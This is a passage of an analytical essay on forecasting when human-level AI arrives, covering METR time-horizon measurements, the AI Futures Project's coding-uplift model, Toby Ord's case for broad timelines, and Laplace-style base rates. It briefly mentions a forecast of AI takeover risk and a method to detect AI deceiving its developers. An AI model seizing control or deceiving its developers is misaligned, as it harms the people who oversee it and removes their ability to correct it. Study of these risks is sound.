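Herbert Simon, who made a prediction for 1985, had no measure of how capable machines were or how fast they were improving, and neither did Good or Minsky. They judged from a handful of programs and a sense that the field was moving quickly. Many people who take today's forecasts of near dates seriously think measurement is the main difference between the old forecasts and the new ones. A forecaster can now measure what AI does, extend the trend, and find out within months whether it has changed.

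The best-known group that forecasts this way is the AI Futures Project, whose leaders made their name with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might develop through 2027. They complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", and filled theirs with numbers that readers could check later. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later because they also gave a good deal of probability to much later years.

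### How METR measures a time horizon

Ordinary benchmarks are little use for forecasting several years ahead. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that we can't forecast scores on tests hard enough to challenge the AI of 2035, because nobody has written those tests yet. To get around this, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR scored each AI model in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) by the length of the tasks it could do, measured by how long they take humans. This let them put GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same graph as models that write complex programs.

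They first assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and had skilled people attempt them. The average time of the people who succeeded became the length of the task. Each AI model then tried the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and either passed or failed. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the model's time horizon. If *h* is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task.

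An AI with a one-hour time horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person an hour, so it isn't reliable for them, though it may finish one in a few minutes. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which would be 15 minutes in this example. METR (2026) warned in a note on the method's limitations that the two horizons are not independent, because two numbers determine the whole fitted curve. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model is no worse at short tasks.

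The fitted curve can also match the results poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in early 2025, solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours and none of those lasting two to four, yet the curve put its 50% success point at 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* uses this case to argue that people were drawing conclusions about AGI and US-China competition from just 14 tasks.

### From one hour to 27 hours

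In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about one hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Going from one hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings. The two measurements were 20 months apart, which implies a doubling time of about 4.2 months. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from one hour, it would have reached about 47 hours. The two doubling times needn't agree, because METR fits its trend to many models and not just to two endpoints. The endpoints also come from different sets of tasks, which is a more serious problem. METR had to write new tasks because measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the old set, according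 to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

An earlier change of tasks shows how much this can matter. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changed, but the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5, from August 2025, rose from 138 minutes to 214. The doubling time implied by GPT-4 and GPT-5 fell from 5.2 months to 3.6, though they are an extreme pair. Across all models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because of the new tasks.

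The human completion times are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thought, the horizon grew from two hours to 54 instead of from one hour to 27, which is 4.75 doublings in both cases. The trend would be wrong only if the errors grew or shrank with the length of the task. This could have happened if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

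A doubling may also be a bigger step at some task lengths than at others. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that AI capability has no good scale on which every step is the same size, as every degree Celsius is. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a clear case of this in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

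This makes the growth of 2023 and 2024 look less impressive, because time horizons were then growing through the easy part of the range. It doesn't account for the growth since March 2025, which was all above 30 minutes. The evidence that software time horizons have been doubling every three to five months is good, but the figure of 27 hours could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The trend has already led forecasters to revise their expectations both down and up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had thought progress in 2025 might be very fast, possibly reaching a horizon of eight hours by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no great leap. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra extended the trend and gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. Within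 weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, more than double the previous best, and Cotra wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's latest figure is 27 hours, so Cotra's original forecast may turn out nearly right, though the tasks have changed.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are mostly software work with a clear test of success. Tasks that can be tested automatically are easier to grade and also easier for AI to learn, since companies can train a model by rewarding it whenever it passes. People nevertheless share METR's graph as evidence that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers, a claim that Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the graph's subtext.

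METR's November update included some tasks that need judgment, and AI did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work, using data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside the companies. Naam estimated from an index of many benchmarks that the best models of September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. OpenAI's data implied a horizon of about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter, and Google's data implied about nine minutes.

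The benchmark figure in this comparison is probably too high, because METR's 27 hours is the horizon for 50% success. On a curve like the one above, with β equal to 1, the 80% horizon would be about seven hours, which still leaves a gap of around 34 times. Naam's critics suggested that some of the tasks people give AI at work may be impossible. That would matter a great deal at the 80% threshold, because if no one could do a fifth of the tasks, even a perfect AI could not succeed on more than 80%.

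A large gap also does less damage to the forecasts if it stays the same size. A factor of 128 is seven doublings, so at METR's rate real work would trail the benchmarks by about two years. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks would lead us to expect. If that continues, the benchmark trend will be a poor guide to when AI can do an engineer's whole job. Four months at one company is a short record, but this is the right kind of evidence, and AI companies could easily publish more of it.

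### The uplift model

The AI Futures Project used to forecast when the automated coder, an AI that the leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, would arrive by extending METR's time-horizon trend. But nobody knows what time horizon such an AI would need, and possibly no finite horizon is enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) therefore switched to relying mainly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Uplift covers the vague and messy tasks that benchmarks leave out, because those tasks are part of an engineer's working day.

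The simple version of their model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so uplift minus 1 is the extra work that AI makes possible. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* the uplift at which the automated coder arrives, and *D* the doubling time, the wait is

*D* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20x. The calculation applies the doubling time to the uplift in excess of 1x, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026, which gives May 2028.

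The assumption of exponential growth has some mathematical basis. By Amdahl's law, the general rule behind Frederick Brooks's limit on programming tools, automating a share *a* of the work speeds up the whole job by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*), so uplift minus 1 is *a*/(1 − *a*). If the automated share follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve from 0 to 100%, this quantity grows exactly exponentially. An uplift of 2x means AI does half the work, and 20x means it does 95%.

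All three inputs are uncertain. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x, from METR's second trial, as roughly a lower bound on present uplift, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave 4x. The estimate of the doubling time also relies largely on such surveys. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which would mean a doubling about every two months, but the earlier survey covered only thirty of the heaviest users of Claude Code, so the two results are not very comparable. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the newest model was unusually far above the company's trend. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to five months out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

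| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Target | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 2.7 | Mid-2027 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 4.2 | Early 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 100x | 6.6 | May 2029 |

The first row of the table is Kokotajlo's estimate, and the other rows change one or two of its inputs. Changing either present uplift or the doubling time can move the date by nearly two years. That is a wide range for an event forecast to be about two years away, but even the latest date in the table is well within ten years.

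### The target and the trend

The target of 20x is a guess. The AI Futures Project lowered it from the 32x in its full model because an AI can replace human coders even if it does some coding tasks less efficiently than they do. The project's earlier targets for time horizons were just as speculative. Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

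Because growth is exponential, guesses about the target do less harm than they seem to. Raising the target fivefold, from 20x to 100x, delays the automated coder by only a year. At METR's latest rate, lowering the required time horizon from three years to one shifts the forecast by less than six months.

A worse error is to choose a target that doesn't produce human-level intelligence even when it is reached, as the roboticist Hans Moravec did in the 1980s. Moravec compared the retina with computer programs that did similar image processing, scaled up the result to the whole brain, and arrived at about 10 trillion calculations per second. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, he extrapolated the long-running growth in computing power and expected a supercomputer to reach that level by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. Supercomputers passed it in the early 2000s but were nowhere near human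 intelligence, because nobody knew what program to run on them.

Moravec's measurements were good and the trend continued, so the record of early forecasts isn't made up only of guesses. He later raised his estimate of the brain's power tenfold, but at the rate computers were improving, this added only a few years. The trend measured the wrong thing. (His own date for robots with human intelligence to be common, within fifty years of 1988, is still open.)

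People who extrapolate today can reply that Moravec measured computing power, which is an input to AI, while they measure what AI can do. A faster computer may lack the software to do a task, but an AI that completes a 27-hour task has demonstrated the ability to do it. This improvement is probably the best reason to trust the new forecasts more than Moravec's. It does not fully answer the objection, because coding uplift is only a proxy for the ability to do every cognitive task.

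### When growth might stop

Exponential growth always ends, and it may end before it reaches the target. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an article written after METR's January update, gives a reason to expect a slowdown. Much of the recent speed came from companies devoting a larger share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training rewards it for success. A company can raise that share from 1% to 50%, but it can't raise it fiftyfold again. The article therefore predicted that time horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. In November, METR reported a doubling every 3.6 months, which equals the article's rate of tenfold a year, so growth had not slowed by then.

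Uplift could hit a different limit. If AI can take over 90% of an engineer's work but people must do the rest, uplift can never pass 10x, however good the AI is at its share. The S-shaped curve would level off below 100%, and the automated coder would not arrive. The AI Futures Project considers it unrealistic that people will always be better at some important coding task, and its full model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all of them. That is surely right in the long run, but the last tenth could still delay the milestone for years. Early data can't rule this out, because curves with different ceilings look much the same at the start.

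For the same reason, these trends can't be extended for fifteen years. If the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would double fifty times by late 2041 and cover tasks that would take one person about 15 trillion working years. Either AI will have passed any sensible definition of human-level coding long before then, or the growth will have slowed. A forecaster can learn a fair amount about 2028 from the trend. It is useful for a 2041 forecast because several quite different assumptions put the automated coder in the first few years of the period, which leaves a decade for whatever comes next.

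### Three methods by the same people

The August update also included a third method, which extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Anthropic's annualized revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the authors expected growth to slow and assumed a rate of five- to sevenfold. They then guessed how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. Time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence.

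It is only a weak reason, because the same three people chose the inputs for all three methods and ran them through the same larger model. They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, and that Lifland had looked at the results of the simple uplift model before settling on uplift estimates. Kokotajlo replied that he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce. But someone who already expects an automated coder in about two years will probably find a five-month doubling time more plausible than a ten-month one, even without calculating.

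Forecasters outside the group have been less confident. *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the research behind *AI 2027*, gave a significant probability to superhuman coders arriving soon, though a lower one than the AI Futures team did. The team's own members also adjust the model's results. With Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. Halstead, who helped build the model, thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. All these figures assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

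### The November update

Less than three months later, the group moved its dates sharply closer. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

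Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters now expect that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best researchers without it. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of that happening before 2029 at 50%. Their estimates of the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

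The new dates again come from several extrapolations. Extending the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028, and extending the share of the company's research that AI has automated gives late 2027. The original model gives February 2027 when restricted to the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. This last date is the least convincing, because the model had just failed badly for reasons the authors did not yet know, and the date relies on the few futures in which it happened to be right.

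The episode supports trusting measured trends on one point, since the forecasters found a large error in under three months and reported it. It also shows that they were much too confident in August, even though three methods had agreed. Unlike Simon, they had predicted too little progress.

The size of the error depends on METR's estimate, which rests on evidence that Anthropic mostly redacted. If overall progress was only 1.3 times as fast as before, AI's own contribution was a speedup of about 1.2 times. Karthik Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people were revising their views too quickly. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic's researchers probably got more computing power for experiments, which would have sped up their work without AI doing more of it. Tadepalli also points out that faster AI research is not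 evidence that AI will soon master every other field, because mastering those fields may require data that researchers can't collect quickly.

These forecasts will at least be easy to check. Simon's readers had to wait until 1985 to check his, but the central prediction of November 2026 will have failed if leading AI companies still want human researchers at the start of 2028.

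## The view that only a wide range of dates is defensible

If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 fails, human-level AI could still arrive in 2030, or not until 2090. The failed predictions of Simon and Good are no help in choosing between those dates, because both men would have been wrong either way. Nor is a rising curve, unless someone knows how high it has to go to reach human level. People who accept both points tend to conclude that an honest forecast puts real probability on the next few years and also on dates several decades away.

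### From McCarthy to Ord

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", founded Stanford's AI project in 1963. According to Muehlhauser, Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy's goal was to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Near the end of that decade, McCarthy wrote in notes for the Stanford AI Project (1972) that human-level intelligence would take "between five years and five hundred years".

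McCarthy's reason was that researchers had not yet identified all the main problems. He was sure that the field needed at least one "major stroke of genius". If one was enough, the rest might take only a few years, but the field might instead need a long series of discoveries. He was writing to persuade the Pentagon to keep funding the work, so he had a strong incentive to promise an earlier date. In 1977 he told a reporter that human-level AI would require "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first.

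Others gave similar ranges. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider estimated that people and computers would think in partnership for about 15 years before machines could do much of the thinking alone, but he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". By 1981 Marvin Minsky was quoting McCarthy's figure as "four to 400 years".

McCarthy attached no probabilities to his range. If each doubling of the wait is equally likely, then 5 to 10 years has the same chance as 250 to 500, and half of the probability falls in the first 50 years, which ended in 2022. Even with a range this wide, someone who held this view in 1972 and has now seen 54 years pass should give human-level AI a definite chance of arriving in the next 15 years, about 11%.

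The philosopher Toby Ord makes the fullest recent case for a wide range in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). Ord forecasts "transformative AI", meaning AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. In August 2026 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that his median was still 2038 but that he couldn't rule out transformative AI arriving in the next nine months.

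Ord argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates. Anyone who is confident in one must think it very unlikely that equally informed peers see things more clearly, when on average that happens half the time. He also argues that many of these people have wide distributions themselves, including some with a reputation for naming early dates. In the forecast Ord cites, Daniel Kokotajlo's single most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a one-in-ten chance of its taking more than about 25 years.

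The argument from disagreement depends on how much weight each expert deserves. Suppose three experts put the chance of human-level AI by 2036 at 10%, 30% and 80%. Weighting them equally gives 40%. A reader who thinks the third has much better evidence might give that expert 80% of the weight and the others 10% each, which gives 68%. Ord is right that the reader shouldn't simply adopt the third expert's 80% estimate, but the reader can't work out the weights from the disagreement alone.

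Kokotajlo's forecast has also changed a lot since Ord described it. By November 2026, he and his colleagues put the chance of reaching much the same milestone before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Ord could fairly reply that a forecast that changes this much in eight months was right to be wide, and that even a 65% chance leaves about a one-in-three chance of a later date.

Some people give wide ranges because, like McCarthy, they think the field still needs an idea nobody has had. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who says "probably 5 to 25 years" because nobody knows when the next basic approach to AI will arrive. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave five to twenty years for AI that can learn as well as a person. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave a median of 2031 but thought he would have no "right to be surprised" by 2028 or by a much longer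 wait.

### How far apart forecasters are now

Taylor also collected the remarks by Altman, Hassabis and Ng in the table below, and Ord's essay gives the forecasts by Amodei, Kokotajlo and Erdil. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, and Ege Erdil co-founded the research group Epoch AI.

| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, early 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
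| Sam Altman, 2025 | AGI | Probably by January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, 2025 | AI that could come up with a theory like relativity | Probably 2028 to 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
| Toby Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world and doubles the pace of science | Median 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, 2025 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
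| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than workers at every task | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | Median 2047, if it happens this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
| Andrew Ng, 2025 | AI that can do any intellectual task a person can | "Decades away or longer" |

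The differing definitions account for only part of this spread.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. That isn't a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, and "high" could mean 20% or 60%. But AI could hardly take over without being extremely capable, so Christiano must think such AI is at least as likely as a takeover by the end of 2029.

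In its forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panelists agree that it exists. This gives the question a clear answer, but the panelists are partly forecasting their own future opinions. If they were slow to agree that a machine met the definition, the correct forecast would be a date after the machine's arrival.

The panel is also very unsure how much AI will matter. The institute asked it to rate AI's importance in 2040 on a scale by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. On average the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which leaves 30% for level 7 or lower. Their average rating had risen only slightly in nine months, from 7.86 to 8.06.

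Knowing which expert to trust would still leave most of this uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between the panel's experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. If "variation" means variance, as it usually does, removing the disagreement would narrow the range by only about 29%.

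Most of the panel's forecasts were far more conservative than those of AI company leaders, and at least one now looks too conservative. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, a year after the forecast.

Large groups have changed their minds quickly. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within five years, according to a graph by the career-advice group 80,000 Hours that Ord reproduces. The combined forecasts of AI researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 had 80% intervals that stretched from a few years to centuries. The researchers' wide range seems more defensible, since forecasters who have just cut their estimate by 90% have little reason to be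 sure of the new one.

### Laplace's rule

A formal version of the view starts from the fact that researchers began trying to build human-level AI in 1956 and have not succeeded in the seventy years since. It does not rely on expert opinion, because the lack of success would be informative even if nobody had made a prediction.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is the same each day but unknown, and that before the first day every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely. For an event that has not happened in *n* trials, his rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that it will happen in the next one. If each year counts as a trial, then after 70 years without human-level AI, the rule gives a chance of 1/72, or 1.4%, for the next year.

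The chance of failure in each of the next *m* years is

(71/72) × (72/73) × … × ((70 + *m*)/(71 + *m*)) = 71/(71 + *m*)

because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. The chance of success within *m* years is therefore *m*/(71 + *m*), which is 12% for ten years and 17% for fifteen. It reaches 50% after another 71 years, in 2097. The 80% interval runs from about 8 years to about 640, which is remarkably close to McCarthy's five to 500.

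However, the rule gives absurd results when applied from the start of AI research. With no failures yet, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within the first ten, which is more optimistic than even Simon was. Because its estimates start far too high, they may still be too high after seventy failures. The researcher Tom Davidson concludes in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* that the rule typically overestimates the chance of things that have never happened before.

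### A more realistic first year

Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), keeps Laplace's method but replaces the 50% with a more sensible chance for the first year. If that chance is 1/*N*, then after *n* failed years the chance of success within the next *m* years is

*m*/(*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson preferred 300, so someone using that value in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance of arriving within 299 years. The table applies the formula to the 70 years up to 2026.

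| Chance in the first year | Next ten years | Next fifteen years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 17% |
| 1 in 50 | 8% | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 8% |
| 1 in 300 | 3% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1% |

Davidson got to 1 in 300 by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to do. He thought the best comparison was with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field sets out to build. He listed eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years, and then allowed for the failures missing from such a list by assuming a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to 1 in 300. He also considered how rarely a technology transforms work and society, which suggested less than 1 in 130, and how often mathematicians settle a well-known open conjecture, which was about 1 in 170 per year. He called all these arguments fairly weak and thought other people could reasonably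 differ from his numbers by a factor of three.

If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, seventy years of failure reduce the yearly chance only to 1 in 370. The 4% figure therefore comes almost entirely from the assumption that AGI was always going to be hard. Someone who says "they've been trying for seventy years, so it won't happen in the next fifteen" is relying mostly on that assumption.

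Starting with too much optimism can lead to too much pessimism later. In the online discussion of his *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson describes someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise trusts Laplace's rule. Under that rule, AGI would almost certainly have arrived by now if it were possible, so seventy years of failure look like strong evidence that it is impossible. When the example is updated to 2026, this person is about 95% sure that AGI is impossible and gives it a 1% chance of arriving in the next fifteen years. That 1% would be about 6% if the person had started with a first-year chance of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 2.

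### What counts as a trial

An obvious objection is that AI research isn't a series of trials. One commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, which explains the method, thought it made no sense to speak of a first trial and called the method useless.

Counting in months rather than years makes little difference in the long run. Laplace's rule gives a 99% chance of success in the first decade when counting in months, compared with 91% in years, but after seventy years without success both give about 17% for the next fifteen years. Davidson also adjusts the probability of success in the first period to fit the unit, so his results hardly depend on the unit even at the start. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, proposed a different correction for the same kind of problem.

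A year in which ten thousand people work on AI seems more likely to produce AGI than a year in which a hundred do, so Davidson also treated each 1% increase in the total research ever done on AI as a trial. He estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so each calendar year counted as roughly two and a half ordinary ones. The 64 years to 2020 became 160 and the 16 years to 2036 became 40. His formula then gives 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%, up from 4% when he counted calendar years. The chance doubles rather than rising two and a half times because the past failures also count for more.

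His third version counted increases in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. This computing power had been growing much faster than research, and this version gave 15%. Davidson weighted the three versions equally, assigned an initial 10% probability to AGI being impossible, and reached an overall estimate of 8% by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. He chose the weights by intuition, so the 8% is partly opinion, but the method makes it easy to see how each judgment affects the estimate.

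AGI did not arrive by 2025, and Davidson had calculated that his probability of AGI by 2036 should then fall to 4.6%. Part of the fall reflects the shorter time left. His assumptions about spending are also out of date. The most expensive training run he knew of, for GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million. In his cautious scenario that figure rose to $100 million by 2036, and in his aggressive one to $100 billion. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so spending passed the cautious scenario's 2036 level thirteen years early. Faster growth in spending means that more trials are coming, which raises the estimate, but also that more have already failed, which lowers it.

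### Visible progress

A more serious objection is that the method ignores everything AI can do. Davidson designed it for an imaginary person who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly updates on how much research and computing power had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. That person would give the same forecast whether AI in 2026 was writing most of Anthropic's code or still struggling with the Tower of Hanoi.

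Davidson left this evidence out on purpose because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust. He acknowledged that for some readers it would be the most important evidence. In 2021 he expected it to lower estimates of the chance of AGI within a few years, because the best systems were so far from AGI. The same kind of evidence would now raise most people's estimates.

The method can't determine how much the existence of today's AI should raise the chance that human-level AI is less than fifteen years away. That depends on judgment. Suppose that AI as capable as today's is ten times as likely to exist if human-level AI is less than fifteen years away as it is if the wait is longer. By Bayes' rule, a starting chance of 4% rises to 29%, and Laplace's 17% rises to 68%. If the ratio is only three, the results are 11% and 39%. People who trust measured trends would probably choose a higher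 ratio than people who remember the first-step fallacy.

Base rates from the past can also stop applying. At a rate of 1 in 170 per year, the Riemann hypothesis had less than a 1% chance of being proved in 2026. A single proof against those odds would be weak evidence that the rate had changed, but AI has changed how quickly mathematicians settle open conjectures, and a calculation based on the old rate would not have predicted that.

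### Making plans with a wide range

Ord argues that people can act on even a very wide range by planning with the probabilities themselves. Kokotajlo's curve from early 2026 gave a 28% chance that AI matching top experts would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. On those figures, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of preparing for the wrong one.

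The vagueness is a bigger problem when people compare one wide forecast with another. Davidson's formula with a first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives about a 3% chance of AGI by the end of 2039, Laplace's rule gives about 15%, and the forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert implies about 20%. Ord gives more than 50% to his version of powerful AI by then, and Kokotajlo gave at least 76% to his. All five forecasts spread their probability over many decades. Ord's argument is a good one against anyone who is certain of 2027 or certain that nothing will happen before 2060, but it doesn't settle whether human-level AI within about thirteen years is a remote possibility or the most likely outcome.

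Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to prepare more for an early arrival of human-level AI than its probability alone would justify, because that is when they will be least ready. He compares a minister who picks whichever plausible date is most convenient to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also doesn't think governments can wait for the uncertainty to clear up, since that probably won't happen until it is too late to do much.

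Ord gives nearly the opposite advice to people who already work on AI risk. He thinks they are hedging strongly against an early arrival of transformative AI and may even be betting on one, though he isn't sure. Founding a research field or training students can take five or ten years to produce results, but the benefits can grow enormously. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, because a book needs about five years to have an effect. But he gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth.

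A late arrival would also happen in a very different world. By 2035 the leading companies could be new ones, China could be ahead in chips, and widespread unemployment could have changed what voters will accept. Ord advises against plans that depend on who is in charge today. He also warns people not to stake their credibility on a near date, and expects some to lose it when 2027 passes without the events of *AI 2027*.

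A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* doubts that the two kinds of work deserve such even treatment. The commenter expects work aimed at an early arrival to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, but thinks work aimed at a late arrival tends to be less useful if AI comes early. For example, a method for detecting whether an AI is deceiving its developers would be useful in 2029 or 2049, but a doctoral program that produces its first graduates in 2033 can't help in 2029. Where this holds, people should put more effort into preparing for early dates than their probabilities alone suggest. It applies less to emergency measures built around the companies and officials of 2026, which may be useless ten years later.

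## How accurate forecasts of AI since 2016 have been, and in which direction they erred

How wide a range of dates a forecast should give depends partly on how far forecasters usually miss. Nobody can check that yet for human-level AI. But since 2016, AI researchers, professional forecasters and enthusiasts have given dates or probabilities for a few hundred smaller milestones, from folding laundry to winning mathematics medals, and many of those deadlines have passed. Some groups expected much slower progress than occurred, while others expected faster progress.

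### The researchers' milestones

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. The survey ran in May and June 2016. Besides human-level AI, it covered 32 narrower milestones, and at least 24 people answered about each. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-funded labs could achieve it within a year, whether or not any lab chose to. The researchers thought 20 of the 32 were more likely than not to be feasible within ten years.

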